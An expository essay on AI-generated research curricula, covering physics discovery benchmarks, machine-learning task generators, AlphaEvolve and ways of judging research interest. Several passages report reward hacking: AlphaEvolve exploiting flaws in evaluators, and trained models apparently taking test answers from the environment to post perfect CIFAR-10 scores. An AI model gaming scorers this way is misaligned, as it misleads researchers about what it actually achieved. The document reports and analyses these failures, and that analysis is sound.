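| Launch speed | Real stopping distance | Friction coefficient that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.05 |
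| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.10 |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.20 |

After a launch at 1 metre per second, the learner estimates the friction coefficient at 0.10 and predicts that a launch at 2 metres per second will carry the puck 2 metres. The puck stops after 1 metre. If the learner raises its estimate to 0.20 to fit this result, its prediction for the next slow launch will also be wrong. More launches would make its average estimate more precise but bring it no closer to the law.

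A physicist would notice that the friction estimate doubles whenever the speed doubles, and would suspect a different kind of drag. The learner has had no practice at this because friction stayed constant throughout each trial in all its simulated worlds, so any disagreement between two estimates was measurement error. The designers could add magnetic drag to the simulator, but they would first have to suspect it was there, which means doing the scientific part of the work themselves.

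### New consequences of known laws

A simulator can still produce new knowledge, because knowing a law is different from knowing everything that follows from it. In the 1950s, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses joined by springs whose force was not quite proportional to their stretch. They had written every law the chain followed, and they expected its energy to spread evenly over all the ways it could vibrate. Instead, nearly all the energy kept returning to the vibration it had started in, and physicists spent years working out why.

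Language models show the same difference on a small scale. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) gave them two-dimensional physics puzzles called Interphyre. The models know mechanics from their training, but at first they almost never succeeded on the two hardest levels. The team then had them run experiments in the simulator and write down reusable lessons. With these lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% and 96% of puzzles on the two levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76%. One lesson was that dropping the object from a lower height made a catapult throw farther. This follows from ordinary mechanics, but the models had to experiment to find it.

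Much of chemistry, materials science and climate science also consists of working out what known laws imply. If a simulator can apply those laws accurately with a practical amount of computing, a curriculum inside it can contribute directly to research. But no amount of computing with the simulator's laws would reveal the puck's magnetic drag.

### Practising inquiry itself

Supporters of simulated practice can accept all this and reply that the point of practice is to learn skills of inquiry that carry over to the real world, not the facts of the simulated one. A learner that had practised comparing its estimates, changing one thing at a time and giving up refuted hypotheses might find the magnetic drag even if it had never seen a magnet. Researchers have built invented worlds with hidden rules to find out how much of this skill AI agents have.

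*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents a text-based world with 120 tasks on eight topics, including radioisotope dating, rocket science and an unknown language. In the "Reactor Lab" tasks, an agent has to measure several crystals with different instruments, work out which property determines their resonance frequency, and use the formula relating the two to tune a reactor. The program scores whether the agent completed the task and whether it took the relevant steps along the way. A person or a language model then checks whether the agent stated the hidden rule.

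The best agent in 2024 completed 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest. Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate completed an average of 66% of the tasks at the two harder levels. They stated only 55% of the knowledge they were supposed to discover, partly because some of them got stuck and tried every possible frequency. Because an agent can also complete a task without discovering anything, Jansen and colleagues score completion and discovery separately.

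Those agents used GPT-4o, which is now very old. *EvoBelief* (2026) reran two of the topics with GPT-5.4. In Reactor Lab, a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting took 65–70% of the relevant steps, up from about 44% for the same kind of agent in 2024, but it still completed no tasks and stated none of the hidden rules. The newer language model was evidently better at handling crystals and instruments but no better at finding the formula. The paper's new method, which has the agent maintain a model of the world that observations can refute, completed most of the tasks.

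DiscoveryWorld uses simplified versions of realistic laws, so an agent can draw on what it already knows. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this advantage by changing the laws. Its 22 worlds include a force that periodically switches between attraction and repulsion, invisible particles that pull on the visible ones, and gravity that fades unusually quickly with distance. An agent has up to 16 rounds to place particles, choose when to measure them, and fit the constants in a proposed law. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the agent must keep its prediction error below 10% of the normal variation in the particles' movement and score at least nine out of ten for its explanation, which another language model marks against a rubric written by experts.

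Wiemann and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five. The best openly available models passed 9% within five attempts.

By September 2026, researchers had raised these scores without training a new model. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 maintain several competing causal explanations, run the experiment on which their predictions differed most, and write down the predictions before seeing the result. The share of worlds it passed rose from 7% to 56% on a single attempt, and from 27% to 64% within five attempts. These percentages are for the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues made public, so they are not directly comparable with the original scores. They show that much of the skill of inquiry can come from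 a procedure that people write, although Zhao and colleagues did not test whether practice would teach a model to follow such a procedure on its own.

Agents do much better when they know what kind of law to look for. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes several tests of this sort. NewtonBench has 324 tasks in which the agent recovers an altered version of a textbook law, and in SciGym it finds the reactions missing from a biological network. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), Yu, Feng and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on three tests. The model identified the rate law of an enzyme reaction 88% of the time when given the relevant variables, recovered 38% of NewtonBench's laws, and passed only 6% of the public DiscoverPhysics worlds on a single attempt. The tests also differ in scoring and other ways, so the missing information may not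 explain the whole difference.

### Good predictions and poor explanations

On DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 had about one-fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's prediction error, but its explanations scored no better, at 0.59 compared with 0.61. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not, while Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both up to the sixteenth round. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

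Yu and colleagues found a similar split when they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a system for tracking its hypotheses and the evidence for each. Its prediction error on the public worlds dropped to a tenth of its previous level, while its explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

Different laws can produce nearly the same movements under the conditions an agent tests. A friction coefficient of 0.10 predicts the magnetic puck well as long as every launch is close to 1 metre per second. A similar problem arose in the world with the periodically reversing force, in two runs that differed only in their random seed. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 measured the particles over long periods, saw their velocities oscillate and found the law. In the other, it measured them only over short periods, during which the force hardly changed, and confidently submitted a law with a constant force.

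Explanation scores can be misleading too. In a world based on a "fractional" version of the equation for gravity, Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave its explanation five out of ten for missing the fractional equation. In two dimensions, one such equation produces exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159, and Qwen3.5 fitted a constant of 0.170. It probably found the right force and lost marks for not naming the equation behind it.

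Good explanations don't guarantee good predictions either. In a world with a simple inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 found the correct law in four of its five runs, but its programs failed when a particle passed straight through the centre.

Other failures resemble the puck example. In the world with invisible particles, neither of the two strongest models ever proposed that such particles existed. Claude Opus 4.7 attributed the extra force to a stronger pull from the visible particles, and GPT-5.5 attributed it to a general pull toward the centre. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near some particles that was 6.7 times as large as its law allowed, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic movement.

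Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 runs that had failed on prediction. In 9 of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, the main problem was that the agent never considered the right kind of law. The same was true in only 6 of Claude Opus 4.7's 30 failures. In 8 of the 30, its experiments could not distinguish between competing laws. The counts are small, and Claude Opus 4.7 was classifying its own mistakes as well as GPT-5.5's, but the results suggest that a model can be good at one part of inquiry and poor at another.

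### Generating laws as well as conditions

People designed every DiscoverPhysics world and wrote its rubric, so the test cannot supply an endless curriculum. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) generates worlds automatically, each as a short program of equations. One world has two populations of organisms and two hidden food stores. Each population feeds on one store and depletes the other, but the agent is told only that it can measure two populations and change a feed rate, and that some readings may be meaningless.

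The agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and proposes equations, and a separate program fits the constants. The final equations must predict the results of experiments the agent has not seen, including some with starting conditions outside the normal range, new interventions, or runs up to ten times as long. No judge grades the agent's explanations. Requiring predictions far from the original data makes it harder, but not impossible, to pass with the wrong mechanism. GPT 6 Astra passed on one of the ecology worlds with equations in which the wrong populations depleted the food stores.

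GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of 80 worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. None of the other seven models solved more than 24.

Ji and colleagues then examined whether the failures came from bad experiments or bad equations. For each of the 490 failed investigations, they fitted the constants of the true equations to the data the agent had collected. In 268 cases, the fitted equations passed the test, so the agent had enough data to succeed if it had proposed the right equations.

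Swapping data between agents gave a similar result. In worlds that GPT 6 Astra had solved, Ji and colleagues fitted its equations to data from agents that had failed, and the equations passed in 193 of 210 cases. When they fitted the failing agents' equations to GPT 6 Astra's data, the equations passed in only 11 of 197 cases.

Revealing the hidden variables helped, but the models still failed in most attempts. When Ji and colleagues gave four models 18 difficult worlds again, now with measurements of every hidden variable, successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72. In a network of twelve connected parts, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash correctly identified all 16 connections but gave them the wrong equations, and its predictions failed.

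These results complicate the reply that skills transfer and facts do not. To propose the right equations, an agent has to know what kinds of mechanisms are possible, such as saturation, delayed feedback or a hidden resource, and this is closer to factual knowledge than to a general method. Practice in many invented worlds could teach a learner more of these mechanisms, which would be valuable in unfamiliar fields.

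Unsatz could plausibly serve as a training curriculum. Its program creates unlimited worlds, runs experiments quickly and scores the answers automatically. But the worlds and the agent's answers all use the same modelling language, which has a fixed vocabulary of mathematical functions, so the agent can always express the correct answer. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption, but Unsatz applies it to a much larger family of worlds, which varies the form of the laws as well as their constants.

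A more general language could include any law that a computer can simulate, but very few of the generated worlds might resemble the real one, the same difficulty Chen and colleagues found with large families. Only about one in 20,000 candidates from Unsatz's mechanics and kinetics generators matched any of 300 named scientific laws, which hints at how rare realistic laws are. Ji and colleagues excluded these matches to prevent agents from relying on memory. Many other candidates may resemble real laws without matching them exactly. Still, a useful training generator would have to favour plausible worlds, and people's sense of what is plausible comes mostly from the laws they already know.

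### Does the skill carry over?

Ji and colleagues also tested whether solving one world helped with another. They built pairs of worlds that shared a mechanism, such as a saturating response, but used it in different equations. Agents that started with correct equations for the first world, either their own or ones the researchers supplied, solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts. Agents without them succeeded in 5 of 64. In a control world that lacked the shared mechanism, these two groups succeeded in 2 of 42 and 1 of 64 attempts, so the correct equations gave no clear advantage there.

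This is good evidence that a mechanism discovered in one world can help in another. It doesn't show whether skill at inquiry also carries over, because a fresh copy of the agent investigated the second world. The copy received the first world's equations but had no memory of the earlier investigation.

Chandra and colleagues came closer to testing the skill itself. They collected the lessons an agent had written on easier Interphyre levels and gave them to an agent facing the catapult level for the first time. Its success rate rose from 11% to 44%. None of the lessons came from attempts at the catapult, so they had to be fairly general. But all the levels run in the same simulated physics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent benefited from better methods or from knowing how that simulator behaves.

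*Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* goes further and trains the model itself with reinforcement learning. It then tests the agents on scientific datasets, business records and data-science tasks. All of these involve analysing existing data, so they don't test whether the agents would choose better experiments.

None of these studies measured whether practice in invented worlds makes an agent better at real experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think that reinforcement learning could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics, because models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one. They caution that higher scores would not show an improvement in scientific discovery more broadly.

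A direct test would train one copy of a model on invented worlds and another, with the same amount of computing, on ordinary mathematics and programming problems. Both would then investigate the same real systems with equal laboratory budgets. The mechanisms in these systems should appear in neither the invented worlds nor the scientific literature, so that an agent could not succeed by remembering them. Researchers could build devices with concealed parts, such as the puck with its magnet, so that they would know the right answer when scoring the results.

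## Can research problems be generated when experiments run on a computer?

In computational research, a program can carry out a real experiment because the whole experiment runs on a computer. In machine learning, the clearest example, a researcher can test whether a new training method improves image classification by coding the method, training a network with it, and measuring the network's accuracy on images it has not seen. There is no reality gap, because the software being tested is the real system. Small experiments take minutes or hours, other people can repeat them, and the result is a number. If curriculum generation can move beyond invented worlds at all, it should work first in computational research.

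### Turning a topic into a working task

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 generate machine-learning research tasks without human help. Each task has a written problem, usually a dataset, a simple working solution called the baseline, and a program that scores any attempt to improve on it. The process has five steps:

1. GPT-5 lists research topics in batches of 20, such as detecting anomalies in tables or playing simple games. Each request includes earlier topics so that GPT-5 does not repeat them.
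2. For each topic, GPT-5 describes a task, picks a measure of success and names a dataset. The system looks for that dataset on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing data and models, and drops the topic if it finds no close match. Otherwise it shows GPT-5 a few rows of the real data. Tasks that need no data, such as games, skip the search.
3. GPT-5 writes the baseline and the scoring program.
4. GPT-5 attempts the task once. If something crashes or the score is not a finite number, GPT-5 rewrites the code and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The system decides at random whether GPT-5 sees the error message and repairs the code or starts afresh. Constant repair tends to preserve a badly designed program, while constant restarting throws away useful work.
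5. GPT-5 attempts each working task many times. The system keeps complete records of the better attempts, for smaller models to imitate. Keeping only attempts that beat the baseline worked best.

Of 1,000 topics, 914 had valid data and 555 became working tasks. To measure difficulty, Cai and colleagues used up to 256 of GPT-5's attempts at each task:

| GPT-5's results on the task | Tasks | Share |
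|---|---|---|
| Consistently beat the baseline | 175 | 31.5% |
| Sometimes beat the baseline | 185 | 33.3% |
| Valid solutions, but none beat the baseline | 123 | 22.2% |
| No valid solution | 72 | 13.0% |

GPT-5 therefore improved on the baseline at least once in 360 tasks. A curriculum generator for GPT-5 would look for the 185 tasks in the second row, where success is possible but not certain. Cai and colleagues take the 195 tasks in the last two rows as evidence that the collection reaches the limits of GPT-5's ability. But some of those tasks may be broken or have baselines that leave no room for improvement, and counting failures cannot distinguish them from tasks that are really difficult.

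The test in step 4 checks only that a task runs from start to finish and returns a score. It does not check whether the score measures what the description asks for, or whether anyone would want the answer. For example, a task whose data accidentally included the correct labels would pass.

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 17,000 of GPT-5's records. They tested the models on MLGym, a set of 13 human-written machine-learning tasks. The overall scores rose by 5.7%, 9.1% and 5.9%. When the team retrained the two larger models with different random seeds, the average gains were 4.4% and 4.0%.

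Much of the improvement came from simply finishing the experiment. Across three runs of each MLGym task, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid solution in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 of 39 afterwards. Untrained models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of turns, while trained models usually escaped this loop.

But some of the scores look wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the two larger models produced four valid results after training, and the published averages and standard deviations imply that all four were 100% accurate. Even the best image classifiers make some mistakes on CIFAR-10, partly because a few of its test labels are incorrect. The largest model also appears to have captioned photographs perfectly in two of three runs, which would require its captions to match human-written ones almost word for word. Either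 the scoring went wrong or, more likely, the models found the answers in the test environment. If GPT-5 sometimes did the same, keeping its attempts that beat the baseline would have taught the smaller models to do it too.

ML-AutoResearch also does not adjust the problems to the learner, which is the last step of a curriculum generator. The success rates in the table show how difficult the problems are for GPT-5, and the smaller models learned by imitating GPT-5 rather than from their own results. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation teaches models to run and refine experiments but does not specifically reward exploration or novelty. They suggest reinforcement learning on the generated tasks as the next step.

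### Recombining parts that people built

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a task generator that avoids broken tasks by using code that people wrote. It covers 14 areas of machine learning, including image classification and the prediction of greenhouse gases. In each area, people divided a working program into modules, such as the network design or the loss function, which measures the errors that training should reduce. DiscoGen makes a task by choosing which modules an AI agent must write and which datasets to use.

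The number of possible tasks in one area is

N = 6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

Here m is the number of modules, and the agent must write at least one of them. Each of the d datasets is available during development, reserved for the final test, or left out, with at least one dataset in each of the first two groups. There are b versions of the underlying program, and the 6 comes from three goals and two starting points. Greenhouse gas prediction has two modules, four datasets and one version, so it gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

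The 14 areas contain about 99 billion tasks in total, but 98% of them come from a single area, multi-agent reinforcement learning. The median area has about 60,000. Many tasks differ only in a dataset or two, though this can matter, because the agents' ranking often changed between datasets.

DiscoGen protects its scores better than ML-AutoResearch does. It creates the final test only after the agent has finished, and it overwrites any changes the agent made outside the permitted modules. An agent therefore cannot raise its score by studying the test data or editing the scoring program.

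A curriculum generator could also adjust difficulty simply by changing how many modules the agent has to write. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a working algorithm 71% of the time when it had to write one module, but only 41% of the time when it had to write all of them. A generator could add modules as the agent improved, much as ADR widened its ranges. Goldie and colleagues propose research of this kind, but they chose tasks at random in their experiment.

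In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an agent that used DeepSeek-V3.2, after seeing how the agent had done. It made 30 revisions, using either the same task throughout or a different task each time. Goldie and colleagues then compared the resulting agents using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the areas that supplied the practice tasks, the agent's rating on the final tests was 965 after practice on one task and 1,067 after practice on 30, which means the second agent would win about 64% of comparisons with the first. In areas left out of the practice, the ratings were 983 and 1,024, but their margins of error overlapped.

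Variety therefore seems to help even without adjusting for difficulty. But the agents still did poor research. None of the three language models Goldie and colleagues tested earned a higher overall rating than the standard algorithms people had supplied. All three models were well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Problems that a program can answer

A language model can also write its own problems when the answers can be found by running a program. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three kinds of questions about short Python programs. In the first, the model is given a program and its input and has to predict the output. In the second, it is given a program and an output and has to find an input that would produce it. In the third, it is given several inputs and outputs and has to write a program that connects them. The same model writes the questions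 and solves them, and Python checks the answers.

The model's reward for proposing a question depends on p, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

Reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

With eight attempts, this reward is highest for a question the model solves just once, whereas Foster and colleagues' p(1 − p) peaks when p is one half. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest questions that the model can still occasionally solve.

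Training began with one trivial program that returned its input. A seven-billion-parameter model already specialized in programming improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems people had selected. Practice on questions about programs had also improved the model's mathematics, but the gains depended heavily on the starting model. A Llama model of similar size gained only 3.2 points overall.

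These are training problems rather than research problems, and the method would need changes before it could generate machine-learning experiments. It runs each proposed program twice and rejects any whose outputs differ, because a program that uses random numbers may have no single right answer. Neural networks normally start from random numbers and see their training examples in random order. Fixing the random seed would make an experiment repeatable, but a technique that won with one seed might lose with another.

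### Searching with an automatic evaluator

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for answers to problems people choose. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program one or more scores. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better earlier programs to a Gemini language model, which proposes changes. It then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the collection from which it draws later examples. The language model's parameters stay the same, so AlphaEvolve doesn't become a better learner as its answers improve.

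For many mathematical problems, the programs are themselves search methods. Each starts from the best solution so far and has perhaps 1,000 seconds to improve it. Methods that make large gains tend to do well early in the search, and methods that make fine adjustments later. So the search has something like a curriculum, although the problem stays the same.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method that also extends to larger matrices, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

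Novikov and colleagues call the automatic evaluator a limitation as well as an advantage, because it "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". According to *CVEvolve* (2026), later systems of this type still assume the user has an evaluation function and the data to run it on. Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, advises computing scores with ordinary code rather than a language model, but allows estimates from simulations. A chemist could therefore use AlphaEvolve by writing a simulator of the reaction, but this would bring back the reality gap.

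The gap between simulated and real results can be small when the simulator's builders have good data. Google had AlphaEvolve search for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, scoring each rule in a simulator that used records of past jobs and machines. The winning rule then recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity in real use, which confirmed the simulator's results. Few laboratories have such complete records of the system they want to improve.

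Even in mathematics, writing a good evaluator takes skill. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it exploited mistakes in the scoring. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is never negative by checking only a finite set of points, AlphaEvolve can find a function that dips below zero between them.

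Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up each of their 67 problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The difference may arise because most of the 67 problems came from the mathematical literature and already specified a quantity to maximize or minimize. Scientists often have to work out what they want to measure.

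Hints from experts also made a large difference. In one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve at first fell well short of the best known construction. The researchers then told it how small the set could be, without explaining how to build one, and it eventually found several sets of about that size. Researchers usually can't give this hint in open research.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions already within reach of existing mathematics, and was probably unsuited to problems that needed a deep new idea. By late 2026, other AI systems had achieved much more.

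### Mathematics with a proof checker

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in topology. The conjecture held that any space that can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere by a continuous transformation can also be matched to it by a smooth one. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere.

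*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) describes two proofs from OpenAI. One has a version in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker tests every logical step. The other uses "lasagna modules", a mathematical tool that Morrison helped invent, and has no Lean version yet, so Morrison says "maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has published an outline that divides the missing Lean proof into research problems whose solutions Lean can check, and has invited people to have their AI systems work on them.

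The verifier checks only statements that somebody has written in Lean. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, while the accompanying papers also cover infinitely many exotic spheres. The judgment that the conjecture was worth settling came from mathematicians rather than Lean, long before OpenAI's model worked on it.

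Machine-learning experiments are less conclusive than proof checkers. A score measures how well a method did on particular datasets with particular random seeds. More computing makes that measurement more precise, but it doesn't prove that the method works elsewhere.

### When one experiment is a long training run

Many machine-learning experiments also take too much computing to repeat often. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates, while its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues say this makes it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 hours, or about 23 years on a single machine. Google can divide the work among many machines, but training a large language model takes far more than 100 hours of computing.

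OpenAI's training of its Rubik's cube policy was a computational experiment that used 64 graphics processors for several months. Measuring the difficulty of a single research problem as thoroughly as Cai and colleagues aimed to would take 256 attempts. If the problem were to improve OpenAI's method, and each attempt required a three-month run, the attempts would take 64 years one after another. Running them all at once would require 16,384 graphics processors.

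Running time and cost already limit much smaller studies. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 461 tasks from published AI papers but ran only some of the agents' code because it took so long to execute. On their hardest tasks, Goldie and colleagues could not afford to keep running each model until it had succeeded three times. They also revised only the agent's instructions because training the agent would have cost too much.

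Researchers usually respond by testing ideas on a small scale first. AlphaEvolve can give a candidate a quick test and run those that need more computation only if it does well. In their fixed set of tasks, Goldie and colleagues let agents develop algorithms on fast datasets and kept the slow ones for the final test. But small experiments have a kind of reality gap too, because an idea that helps a small network may not help a large one.

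DiscoGen's results hint at this problem. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a single module, it rated 92 points below the standard algorithms on the datasets it had practised with and 134 points below them on the new ones. The gap also widened for a second model but narrowed slightly for the third. The new datasets differed in content as well as running time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

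Goldie and colleagues suggest using DiscoGen's results to train a model that predicts how well an algorithm will perform, which would let agents skip many of the training runs. They expect existing language models to predict this poorly, because the algorithms most worth evaluating would be better than any that people have designed, and so would differ from the examples the models have learned from.

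## Can a machine tell which research problems are worth posing?

Programs can generate machine-learning problems that run and that AI agents can sometimes solve, but neither ML-AutoResearch nor DiscoGen checked whether anyone would want the answers.

A good research problem is one that a researcher can attempt, that is neither too easy nor too hard, and whose answer would matter. Trials can show whether a generated problem meets the first two conditions, but not whether its answer would matter.

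Suppose a program assigns an automated laboratory the task of finding a mixture of sugars and salts on which baker's yeast grows a colony 2 millimetres wide in 40 hours. The laboratory can attempt this because its robots can mix the ingredients and a camera can measure the colony. The program can adjust the difficulty by changing the allowed error in the width until the learner succeeds about half the time. But no biologist needs a colony of that width, and the program could generate thousands of equally pointless targets.

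Now suppose the program sets the task of finding a mixture of approved drugs that stops a drug-resistant fungus from growing. The robots and camera would do much the same work, and the success rate might be the same. This answer would matter because people die of such infections, a fact the program could not learn from its trials.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (2023) similarly distinguished learnable tasks from interesting ones, and proposed using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Researchers had tried to define interestingness with formulas, but systems that optimized for those formulas went wrong. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may have learned what people find interesting without a formula.

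In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues use language models at two points to judge which tasks are worth posing. Claude 3 Opus receives five tasks that a simulated robot has learned and five that it has failed, and proposes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. It then writes the environment and the reward as code. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way. If the task is kept, the robot trains on it for about an hour, and the outcome goes into the archive that guides later proposals.

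In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1. One of the learned tasks combined the gaps in one earlier bridge with the moving segments of another. In a separate run, the team asked only for interesting tasks, without requiring them to be learnable, and the robot learned none of them. When the team instead stopped judging whether tasks were interesting, the tasks became less varied. These few runs suggest that a generator has to select separately for interest and suitable difficulty.

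Neither of the two main tests of OMNI-EPIC shows that people would find its tasks interesting. One used a language model to place each task on a map according to its text, then measured how much of the map the tasks covered. This measures variety, but varied tasks can still be pointless. The other counted the tasks that the robot learned and that a language model judged interesting. Every task the robot learned passed, which is unsurprising because a language model had already filtered them. Fifty people also watched videos of the robot, but they only judged whether it had completed its task, as a check on the automatic success detector.

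Many automated research systems have no comparable filter. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that only 38% reported any method for checking that an idea was new. The figure is approximate, because the survey's coders agreed less on this question than on whether a system had released its code. Novelty is also easier to check than importance, since a system can search the literature for earlier versions of an idea but cannot look up how important the idea will become.

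### Judging ideas before and after the work

Experts also find it hard to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for improving how people prompt language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers chose a topic, then received an idea at random without knowing its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know the source had scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects.

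| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | How much further AI ideas fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas were ahead on every measure before the work and behind on every measure afterwards. The final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that they were worse.

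Reviewers who saw only the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. For most measures, proposal scores were only weakly correlated with project scores. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting.

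The study has several limits. All the ideas concerned prompting, so that one person could finish the work in three months. The study also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, though only one stopped because of the idea itself. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which may have made the results less convincing, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

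The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so carrying out one idea cost about $2,700 in pay alone. Collecting many such scores for a curriculum generator to learn from would be too expensive. The generator would have to rely on judgements made before the ideas were carried out, which were unreliable.

### Searching without a fixed goal

Kenneth Stanley argues that a fixed objective can block discovery. The steps that lead to an important result often don't look like progress toward it, so a system that keeps only what looks like progress will discard them. Lila Sciences traces this view to Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and students built in 2007. A visitor picks an image, the program produces mutated versions of it, and the visitor picks again. Stanley once picked an image that looked like an alien's face, and several generations later it had turned into a racing car. A program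 that scored images by their likeness to a car would not have favored the face.

Stanley and collaborators later developed algorithms that search for different outcomes rather than the best one. "Quality-diversity" algorithms search for outcomes that are both different and good by keeping the best example of each kind. An ordinary optimizer searching for a restaurant in San Francisco would return the one with the highest rating, while a quality-diversity algorithm would return the best at each price in each neighbourhood. That list would still be useful if the highest rating turned out to be the wrong goal.

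Stanley also distinguishes finding a question from answering one. In Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*, he describes solving a given problem as "somewhat orthogonal" to having an interesting idea without knowing what the problem is. If he is right, better reasoning models would not necessarily choose better problems.

Stanley's team at Lila now has nine people, and the company's laboratory projects include mRNA medicines and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. Lila's account gives no results from these projects. One team member, Joel Simon, designs programs that record a language model's earlier suggestions and prompt it for ideas that differ from them. The team planned to publish a set of papers in autumn 2026, along with a white paper whose topics include how to judge whether an idea is interesting. Thomas Sheppard, who kept the rejected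 diamonds, thinks that truly transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough.

Picbreeder is weaker evidence for automation than it appears, because people made every choice. It shows that a search without a fixed goal can work when people decide what is interesting. A program that looked only for novelty might fill a laboratory with yeast colonies that differ only in width. The racing car and the diamonds are also both successes, and nobody has counted the images and crystals that led to nothing useful.

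Fixed goals have produced important results too, including OpenAI's exotic sphere. Stanley's argument is most convincing for distant goals, where nobody knows which intermediate results will help. It matters less when a good score means the answer is close.

### Learning importance from past science

A model might learn which research is worth doing from the long record of which work other scientists found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other, and trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders of the pair.

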